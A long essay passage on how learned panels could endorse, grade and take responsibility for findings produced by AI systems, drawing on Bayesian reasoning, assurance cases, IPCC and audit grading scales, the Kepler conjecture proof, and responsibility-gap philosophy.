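The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system's track record gives each new finding an 80% chance of being true, so that 800 of every 1,000 are true. An audit passes 95% of true findings and 50% of false ones. A spot check passes 99% of true findings and 60% of false ones.

| Evidence so far | True findings left | False findings left | Odds of being true | Probability |
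|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | 800 | 200 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Passed the audit as well | 760 | 100 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Passed both checks, which fail independently | 752 | 60 | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |
| Passed both checks, but the spot check passes every false finding that the audit passed | 752 | 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| Passed both checks, which share as few misses as possible | 752 | 20 | 38 to 1 | 97% |

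The audit multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9. If the two checks fail independently, the spot check multiplies them by a further 0.99 ÷ 0.60, or 1.65.

The spot check is equally accurate in the last three rows. Across all 1,000 findings, it passes 99% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. In the fourth row it does slight harm, because the audit has already removed the false findings it would catch, so it rejects about eight true findings and no false ones. A second check therefore helps only to the extent that it catches false findings the first one missed.

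To find out how much that is, the panel would have to run both checks on the same set of findings known to be false. The panel also needs to know where the 80% came from. If the laboratories tested only findings that had already passed an audit, the track record reflects the audit, and multiplying by 1.9 would count the audit twice.

A panel that has gone to this much trouble may be disappointed by even 93%. To get from 80% to 99%, the checks would have to multiply the odds by about 25, but together these two multiply them by about three.

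Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a claim that rests on both testing and a formal proof that the software meets its specification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt by two-thirds. But if the specification is wrong, the proof may establish the wrong thing and the testers may judge the results by the wrong standard. Littlewood and Wright also found that an entirely favourable second line of evidence can lower confidence. The fourth row above is a small example of this. Among findings that have passed the audit, false ones are slightly more likely than true ones to pass the spot check, so passing it is very weak evidence against a finding.

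### When one AI system checks another

Suppose the panel asks a second AI system to check the first one's finding. How much its approval should raise the panel's confidence depends on how often it accepts the first system's false claims. In tests on toxicology claims from many sources, the second system accepts 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If the same rates apply to the first system's claims, approval raises the probability that the finding is true from 80% to 95%. But if the two systems share many errors and the second accepts 60% of the first's false claims, approval raises the probability only to 86%.

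Models from different companies share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller, weaker ones. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones roughly doubled a measure of how much independent information the group provided, but the group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A checker therefore has to be competent as well as different from the model it checks.

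Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models judge whether AI work met a list of requirements, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. How close these figures are to what independent errors would produce depends on how often the models are wrong. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent models that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%, and those that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%.

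The panel can improve its chances of catching an error by giving the second system different evidence, such as old animal studies, because the second system may accept the same mistaken measurement if it reads only the first system's report.

### Assurance cases

Engineers can weigh such evidence together in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. When the claim is about safety, they usually call it a safety case. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and railways. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the company's own training runs and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

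Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, set out a strict version. The main claim sits at the top of a tree, smaller claims support it, and evidence supports those. For the toxicologists, it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the compound is safe for adults at the stated dose.
- **Supporting claims:** the system is reliable on compounds of this kind; the developers produced this finding in the same way as the earlier ones; the compound does not damage liver cells.
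- **Side claim:** together, these cover every serious way in which the finding could be wrong.

For each piece of evidence, the assessors must ask whether they would expect to see it if the claim were false. They must also search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers have validated a testing tool against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that evidence may be worth nothing for the changed parts. A track record from an old version of an AI model has the same weakness.

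The toxicologists' argument would probably fail at the side claim, since nobody has looked at the heart or kidneys. Writing this gap down is useful because a panel with three favourable results could easily overlook it.

It is less clear that anyone should calculate an overall probability from such a tree. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposed methods. They found little evidence that any gives trustworthy results in practice, and showed that some give implausible ones. In one counterexample, the assessors' confidence that they have listed all the hazards falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the resulting confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

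Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method avoids this because they would reject an argument with such a weak side claim before calculating anything. They also consider overlap between grounds. If assessors are 49% confident on each of two grounds, their combined confidence is 74% if the grounds are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

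However, in one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, adding a second method lowers the confidence figure. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a second method gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. The result should not fall below the 95% from testing alone, even if the second method adds nothing. The mistake understates confidence, but it still supports Graydon and Holloway's demand for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which uses Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method, reports that practitioners also doubt whether a reliable absolute figure is possible.

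Other critics object to the way people write safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the inquiry, said that the safety case produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe "when manifestly it was not". He listed "audits of process only" and "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings of the military's safety cases. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the engineer Nancy Leveson blames confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is.

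The reviewers of DeepMind's argument dealt with this by trying to show that the system was not safe, writing three "counter-cases" against important parts of the argument. They also declined to publish numerical estimates, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. A panel could do both with little effort. It could ask two members to write the best case that the compound is dangerous before they read the developer's report, and it could leave numerical estimates out of what it publishes.

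Little is known about whether assurance cases prevent accidents. *Safety Cases*, by Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins, finds very little research that evaluates them as a whole. So the panel has good reason to use an assurance case to set out its reasoning and assumptions, but much less reason to trust a single percentage at the top of the case.

### Three findings

For **a proof with a formal version**, the direct check provides almost all the evidence. Suppose that, judging by the system's record, a theorem has only a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If true theorems nearly always pass the Lean check and the specialists' reading of the formal statement, and only one false theorem in 1,000 does, then passing raises the odds to about 111 to 1, or 99%, and the record hardly matters after that. The main remaining danger is a misstated theorem, which a second kernel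 would not catch, so the society should spend any extra money on another specialist. It should then sign an outright statement that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

**A drug target that a laboratory can test within a year.** A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug could act on to treat disease. Suppose an AI system reports that blocking a certain protein slows scarring of the liver, and that 30% of the system's earlier targets proved real. The laboratory test is the strongest ground here. If it confirms 90% of real targets and 10% of false ones, a positive result raises the probability from 30% to 79%. A second positive result from an independent laboratory raises it to 97%, but if both laboratories use the same contaminated cells, the second result adds little or nothing.

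A medical society should not vouch for the target before the test. Waiting does patients little harm, because a new drug would take many years to develop anyway. In the meantime, the society could say that the target is worth testing, based on the track record and an audit of how many other proteins the system tried. After two good results, it could say that blocking the protein slows scarring in the animals or cells tested, but not yet that it helps patients.

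**A forecast of a policy's effects over thirty years.** Suppose the system forecasts that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce the number of people with diabetes by 10% in thirty years. No current AI system has a record of thirty-year forecasts. Researchers could ask it about policies from the 1990s, but it may have learned in training how those turned out. Researchers could also check after a year whether people were buying fewer sugary drinks, but that would not show whether those people would switch to other sweet foods or a later government would abolish the tax. Even after thirty years the answer may be disputed, because nobody will have seen the same country without the tax.

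The process audit is the strongest of the three grounds here, mainly because the other two are so weak. Auditors can change the assumptions and see how much the forecast changes. But nobody knows how often false thirty-year forecasts pass such an audit, so we can't soundly convert a pass into a probability that the forecast is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise conjectures that high confidence is very hard to reach when it depends on judgements about uncertain future outcomes.

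A body of economists or doctors should therefore not vouch for the 10% figure. The government still has to decide about the tax, and the body could help by certifying how the developers made the forecast and naming the assumptions that matter most. If sales of sugary drinks fall in the first year, the body could vouch for that fall.

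## What should a partial endorsement say?

A body of economists could vouch for a fall in sales of sugary drinks but not for a thirty-year forecast about diabetes. Often, though, a signatory will want to endorse a finding to some degree, or endorse only part of it. Doctors, climate scientists and auditors have long had standard terms for this. They use some to grade the claim and others to grade the evidence or the checking behind it.

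### Five grading scales

| Scale | Grades | What people grade with it |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High, moderate, low, very low | The evidence for an estimated effect |
| IPCC confidence | Very high to very low | The evidence for a finding and how far it agrees |
| IPCC likelihood | Virtually certain to exceptionally unlikely | The claim |
| Audit opinions | Unmodified, qualified, adverse, disclaimer | The accounts, or the auditor's inability to check them |
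| Assurance levels | Reasonable, limited | The amount of checking |

Many panels that write medical guidelines use GRADE, which an international working group began to develop in 2000. When a panel assesses how much a drug reduces heart attacks, for example, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the grade if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with one another, involve the wrong patients or outcomes, or contain too little data, or if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. It can raise the grade of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large. A high grade means that the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. The panel grades its recommendation separately, because a small benefit may not justify unpleasant side effects, even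 if the evidence for it is excellent. An AI system's prediction is neither a trial nor an observational study, so the toxicologists would first have to decide which grade it starts at.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, explain. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, which readers should not interpret as a probability. If the authors can estimate a probability, they may use a likelihood term instead:

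| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should use these likelihood terms only when their confidence is high or very high. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be very confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, but nobody has comparable grounds for saying 50% about the sugar tax. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors would report that and give no probability.

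Auditors choose an opinion by asking what is wrong and how much of the accounts it affects. If they find nothing materially wrong, they give an unmodified opinion. Otherwise, international standards give them these options:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence, and there could be an error | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

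An auditor who couldn't examine one of an oil company's fields might write that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects on that field's value. If the company had lost most of its records, the auditor would disclaim an opinion. A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor has enough evidence and concludes that the accounts are wrong. A panel that can't assess an AI finding should likewise say that it is not rejecting the finding.

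A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states a positive opinion. A review involves less work and gives only limited assurance, so the accountant reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. An accountant who checks less is less likely to find an error, so this statement is informative only with a description of the work. International assurance standards require the report to include that description and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in an audit.

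### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 and checked those by computer. The manuscript had about 250 pages, and the code and data took up three gigabytes.

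The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned twelve referees to the proof instead of the usual one to three. They held seminars for whole academic years. Since they couldn't inspect all the code, they made consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the programs' assumptions and logic. They found no errors. By 2003 Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the referees, had reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound. But they could not certify it, and Robert MacPherson, an editor, told Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy".

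The editors of the *Annals* planned to print a note saying that parts of the paper could not be checked, but according to MathWorld, the published version has no such note. The magazine *Plus* reported that they decided to publish the theoretical part and leave the computer part to a more specialised journal. An abridged proof appeared in the *Annals* in 2005, and the full proof came out in 2006.

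The editors also adopted a general policy, which is still on the *Annals of Mathematics*' Editorial Board page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against rounding errors, programming mistakes and faulty hardware, which is something like a process audit. The policy is sensible, but readers of Hales's paper could not learn from it which parts of his proof nobody had checked.

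A reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of papers, distinguished between what people had checked in a proof, how the theoretical part looked, and what mathematicians believed about the whole. *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) quotes the review's verdict that nobody had managed to check every detail, that "the theoretical part seems to be correct", and that most mathematicians took the whole proof to be correct.

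Hales wanted more than this, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof in HOL Light and Isabelle, which are proof assistants like Lean. An international team finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work years and about half a million lines of code. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) reports that checking the inequalities alone takes about 5,000 hours of processor time, but that at least three groups have checked everything. Even then, refereeing the paper on the formal proof took another three years, as Davenport and colleagues note.

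Whether the referees' 99% was justified depends on what they were 99% certain of. If they meant that the Kepler conjecture is true, they were right, but most mathematicians already believed that, and the *Annals* had asked about the proof. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report correcting hundreds of small errors. The most significant error they mention was in the original argument for the proof's most technically difficult estimate. They had also redesigned the proof, so they decline to claim that the original is free of errors. The referees were wrong if they meant that the 1998 proof contained no mistakes, but probably right if they meant that experts could repair any mistakes in it.

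### How readers take such language

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' estimates differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms, even when they could consult those definitions.

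A larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences. One group saw the sentences as they appear in the report, with the table of definitions. The other group saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's ranges:

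| Term | Words, with a separate table | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the authors intended. The vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting numbers beside the words roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two most extreme terms, but about two-thirds were still wrong.

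Another remedy is to redefine terms such as "very likely" to match ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes methods for doing this. Ranges based on Americans' answers matched about 40% of British and Australian answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Part of this improvement comes from lowering the standard, since a reader who thinks "very likely" means 80% now counts as correct. An author who means 95% still needs a way to convey it.

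Negative terms such as "unlikely" can cause a different problem. The IPCC recommends calling a low-probability outcome "unlikely" rather than saying it has "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested this advice in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). According to a news report, *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), their survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK found that some of the IPCC's wording made scientists seem divided and predictions seem extreme or implausible.

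These were members of the public reading about the climate, and regulators might do better with a report in their own field. But the toxicologists have another reason to prefer numbers. By the IPCC's definition, they could call a compound "very likely" safe even if it had a 9% chance of being dangerous, and most doctors would want to know that beforehand. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating the chances of both outcomes, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving.

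### Labels for AI findings

Researchers have begun to propose similar scales for work done with AI. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, would have mathematicians label the reasoning and the computation in a proof separately:

| Level | Reasoning (A) | Computation (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has completely checked it | The result doesn't depend on any |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked all of it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as plots |
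| 2 | An independent expert checked it | A rigorous certificate, such as one using exact arithmetic |
| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone independently reproduced the certificate, or formally verified its checker and its link to the theorem |

The weakest essential part determines the overall assessment. If a proof reduces a theorem to a calculation, and nobody has checked the reduction (A-0), the theorem remains provisional however good the calculation is. Accepting responsibility for a paper, as OpenAI did for its ten results in August, does not by itself earn A-1. Those results could qualify for A-3 because of their Lean proofs, if the formal statements match the theorems.

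Appel and Haken's proof would get roughly A-2 and N-3, because the referees worked through the reasoning and ran an independent program. Hales's referees gave a single figure, 99%, but with two such labels they could have shown that they were less sure of his computation than of his reasoning.

The weakest-part rule suits reasoning in which every step is necessary. It would rate the toxicologists' finding too low if the track record alone were enough to support it. In that case, adding a poor laboratory test would not make the finding provisional.

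*Grading the Graders* (2026) proposes levels for the methods people use to check AI reasoning. The lowest level, L0, is a model's assurance that it has checked its own answer. Substituting a solution back into an equation is L2, and a proof system for a whole domain, such as the one that checks how programs in the language Rust use memory, is L4. The paper treats L5, a complete checker for every kind of problem, as impossible. Like the A and N labels, these levels describe the checking, and none of them is a probability that the claim is true.

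Software could assign some labels automatically and leave the doubtful cases to people. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes having a person review a claim if, for example, the tools disagree about it or it has more than one reading. The paper acknowledges that a claim will appear to have no problems if every tool misreads it in the same way.

People may also use a good label for the wrong purpose. Lee calls this danger inference by false ascent. Her examples include the journal impact factor, which began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People came to treat it as a measure of scientific impact in general, and then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

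Another of her examples is a set of AI models that predict whether studies will replicate. Their developers counted a study as replicated if the team that repeated it judged that it replicated. By that measure, 39% of the psychology studies in the training data replicated. When researchers pooled the original and new data, 68% of the studies showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The pooled figure is more relevant to how much confidence a claim deserves, yet the developers, who had trained their models on the first measure, suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings.

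"A-3" too could easily begin as a label for one formal statement and end up in a press release as proof that the whole paper is correct and important. A signatory can make this harder by writing the label out in full, with the name of the file and the statement that Lean checked.

### A statement the toxicologists could sign

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow a trial of the compound in 1,000 people. With invented details, the panel could write:

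> In the planned trial, at most one of the 1,000 adults who take 50 mg of the compound a day for 12 weeks will suffer serious liver injury, as the trial protocol defines it. Version 4.2 of the developer's AI system produced this finding, and we cannot explain why the system reached it. We ran the same version on 40 similar compounds with unpublished trial results, and it was right about 38. Independent auditors, named below, examined the data, code and logs for this finding and found no undisclosed runs, but they could not see the system's training data. We tested the compound on liver cells and saw no damage. We have not examined effects on the heart or kidneys, effects after 12 weeks, or effects on children, pregnant women or people with liver disease. Based on the 40 compounds alone, we put the chance that the claim is true at 93%. This statement is for deciding whether to begin a closely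 monitored trial, and is not a reason to prescribe the compound. We will withdraw it if the system is wrong about four or more of the next 20 similar compounds we test, or if anyone finds a serious error in the data or an undisclosed run. If a second patient suffers serious liver injury, we will announce that the claim is false. We will review this statement by 1 December 2027, or when the trial ends if that is sooner, and publish the result.

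The claim is much narrower than "the compound is safe", and when the trial ends, people will be able to tell whether it was true. The panel gives no extra credit for the audit or the liver test because it hasn't measured how often false findings pass them. If the system's error rate is 7%, it has less than a 5% chance of being wrong about four or more of the next 20 compounds, so four or more errors would be a good reason to doubt the figure.

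The 93% comes from the rule of succession and applies only if this compound is like the other 40, which is for the toxicologists to judge. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest asking members to write down their own assessments before any discussion. If several toxicologists thought the compound was unusual, the panel should lower its figure and explain why.

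The review date commits the panel to looking again, whereas the Clay Institute's two-year wait mainly gives other people time to do so.

### Taking credit and escaping blame

A critic could object that the panel cannot lose by signing this. If the trial goes well, the panel has endorsed a safe compound, and if patients are injured, it can point to the 7%. Its name may also have helped the manufacturer get permission for the trial.

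The panel can reply that anyone can score its probabilities against what happens, just as it scored the AI system's. It has some chance of being caught if its figures are too high, but that chance depends heavily on how often it signs. Suppose it always states 93%, and critics object if it makes so many errors that a panel with a true rate of 93% would rarely make as many:

| Statements with known outcomes | Critics object at | Chance of this if 93% is correct | Chance of this if the true rate is 80% |
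|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more errors | 3% | 32% |
| 50 | 8 or more errors | 2% | 81% |

So after ten statements, a badly overconfident panel would probably go unnoticed. Even 50 might not be enough if they all depended on one AI system, because the errors could come in clusters. Credit-rating agencies grade enough bonds for outsiders to measure the agencies' accuracy, but most learned societies would sign far fewer statements. The panel could give critics more evidence by also publishing predictions that people can check sooner, such as how many patients will have abnormal liver tests after four weeks.

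The panel could also protect its score by being vague or too cautious. Nobody could mark the European Mathematical Society wrong for saying that a problem "may" have been resolved, whatever happened to the proof. A panel that gave every finding a 50% chance of being true would get a bad Brier score if most of them were true, but a society that used only words like "may" couldn't be scored. The objection is therefore strongest against hedges without numbers, and against limited assurance from people who don't describe what they did.

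A partial endorsement also works when nobody will learn for decades, if ever, whether the claim was true. If a body put the chance that a sugar tax will work at 70%, the members who signed would probably have retired before anyone could score the estimate. They could instead follow the IPCC's practice and describe the evidence without giving a probability. If they can't assess the evidence either, they could disclaim an opinion, as auditors do, which would give the government very little to quote in support of the tax.

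Scoring does not undo the credit that the panel has already received. The manufacturer could put "endorsed by leading toxicologists" in an advertisement and leave out the 7% probability. The panel could let the manufacturer use its members' names only alongside the probability and the list of what they did not check. The panel could also promise in advance to announce a failure as prominently as it announces the endorsement.

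## Can a body be answerable for an error it could not have caught?

Suppose the regulator allows the trial because of the panel's statement, and two patients suffer serious liver injury. The panel announces that its claim was false, as it promised to. One of the patients asks who will answer for her injury. The toxicologists could truthfully say that they tested what they could, disclosed the 7% risk, and had no way of finding the error in the system's answer. If it makes sense to blame people only when they could have done better, nobody should blame the toxicologists. But then it is hard to see what the patient gained from their signature. If people blame them anyway, the panel looks like a scapegoat for a system that somebody else built.

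### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. His premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns, however, may do something that neither its manufacturer nor its user could have predicted. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible, which leaves what he calls the responsibility gap.

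Matthias also rejects two ways of closing the gap. The first is to have an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and points out that nobody would need the program if there were enough experts to check its diagnoses. The second is to rely on statistics. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't establish who is responsible when one goes wrong. Both points apply to the toxicologists, who are relying on a success rate because no expert can check the finding.

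Matthias's argument applies less strongly to the panel than to the people who build or operate a machine, because the panel controls whether to sign even though it doesn't control how the AI system behaves. He also thinks society cannot realistically do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't perform the same tasks. That may be true of a rural clinic with no pathologist, but a learned society can nearly always decline to sign. Some philosophers doubt that machines create any special responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) argues that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

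### The moral crumple zone

People often find someone to blame even when control was shared. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the sensor problem, which Airbus already knew about and had begun to fix by replacing the parts, and to the controls, which didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Because the autopilot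 had worked as its certificate required, the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

The person in the crumple zone may deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors still declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

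A panel of toxicologists could easily end up in this position. After the injuries, the developer could point out that independent experts had endorsed the finding, and journalists would find it easier to name those experts in a headline than to describe an error in a neural network. The panel's agreement to sign doesn't by itself make the arrangement fair, since the safety driver also agreed to take her job.

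Rules for AI authorship could put individual researchers in the same position. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes giving each "AI scientist" a public identifier linked to at least one human, who would be responsible if a paper turned out to contain fabricated data. This would help readers who now can't find anyone to ask. The linked person would normally operate the system, and so have more control over it than an outside panel does. But the proposal doesn't require that person to be able to check the work.

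Elish describes one case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests the panel should get access to the developer's logs before it signs, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure before the public decides whom to blame.

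### Taking responsibility without fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Blaming him would be wrong, but most people would think badly of him if he told the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable without being at fault. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He takes the main idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver can't undo the accident, so the next best thing is to tell the parents what happened, show them that he took care and acknowledge his part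 in it.

Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes the parents. It seems a good explanation, although someone could accept that the driver owes them all this and prefer to call it decency.

The toxicologists are probably answerable for the injuries under Kiener's test. They invited people to rely on their word about safety, so they had a duty to guard against calling a dangerous compound safe. Their statement also helped cause the injuries if it persuaded the regulator to allow the trial. If the regulator would have allowed the trial anyway, it is less clear that they contributed to the injuries.

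The panel can avoid depending on that point by making a commitment in advance. David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that people can, by an act of will, make themselves responsible for something they would not otherwise be responsible for, such as the actions of their child or their country. This resembles promising, which also creates a new obligation.

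Someone can take on only some forms of responsibility in this way. *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The toxicologists can't become blameworthy by volunteering for blame, and if they were careful, telling the patient that the injury was their fault would be misleading. But they can assume obligations to explain, correct, withdraw and compensate, and then fulfil them. Similarly, a shop that offers a warranty on a kettle replaces it if it breaks, even if nobody in the shop could have seen the defect.

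### Answering for the finding or for the decision

The panel could instead accept responsibility only for its decision to endorse the finding. It would then have to show the injured patient how it tested the system, why it chose 93%, and why it didn't wait for more evidence. If its reasons were good, it would owe her nothing more. If it answers for the finding as well, it also has to help find out what went wrong, warn others relying on the same claim, and pay any compensation it promised, even if its reasons were good.

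On Shoemaker's view, the panel is, strictly speaking, answerable only for its decision, because only the decision reflects its judgement. This seems right as long as the panel has promised nothing else, since a promise can add an obligation that depends on whether the finding is true.

The patient can't judge whether the panel was careful, and proving that it wasn't could take years. But if the panel has promised to pay whenever its claim is false, she only has to show that a second patient suffered serious liver injury.

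A graded endorsement complicates this, because one failure doesn't show that 93% was wrong. The panel can still promise compensation, such as a total of €500,000 to injured patients whenever a claim it put at 93% turns out to be false. If 93% is right, the panel should expect to pay an average of €35,000 per endorsement. If only 80% of such claims are true, the expected average rises to €100,000. An insurer asked to cover the promise would have good reason to examine the panel's figure before setting a premium.

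However, the money would not make the compound safer or help a patient who would not have joined the trial without the endorsement. If the developer quietly reimbursed the panel, the money also wouldn't give the panel much reason to be careful.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A commitment to answer for a finding is worth little unless the signatory can refuse to sign, has the money and access to investigate, has something to lose, and is independent of the developer. Credit rating agencies formally met some of these conditions before the 2008 financial crisis, and their failure suggests how the others can go unmet.

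The agencies grade the risk that a borrower will not repay. Before the crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities that few investors could analyse for themselves, so investors relied heavily on the grades. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that grade in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave triple-A grades to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year, and it downgraded 73% to junk, meaning a serious risk of default.

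The agencies were formally free to refuse a rating, but the banks that created the securities chose and paid the agency, and could go to a competitor. When the Commission asked Gary Witt, a former Moody's manager, whether banks threatened to do so, he said, "All the time." PIP's certifier also depended on the company it was certifying. The problem for an advisory group such as AGMAI is that it has no decision-making power at the companies it advises and can withhold only its own approval.

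Moody's had the money to investigate, but it rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) before it developed a model specifically for them in late 2006. The agencies generally didn't verify the loan data that the banks supplied. For securities built out of other mortgage securities, they also needed estimates of how likely the parts were to fail together, and Witt told the Commission that Moody's analysts had "made them up". The parts did fail together when house prices fell across the country.

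The agencies could have caught many of these errors, so they are not a clean example of a body facing an error it couldn't catch. But they show that a long record and a valuable reputation may not be enough. The ratings looked reliable while house prices were rising, and by the time outsiders could score them properly, thousands had failed at once.

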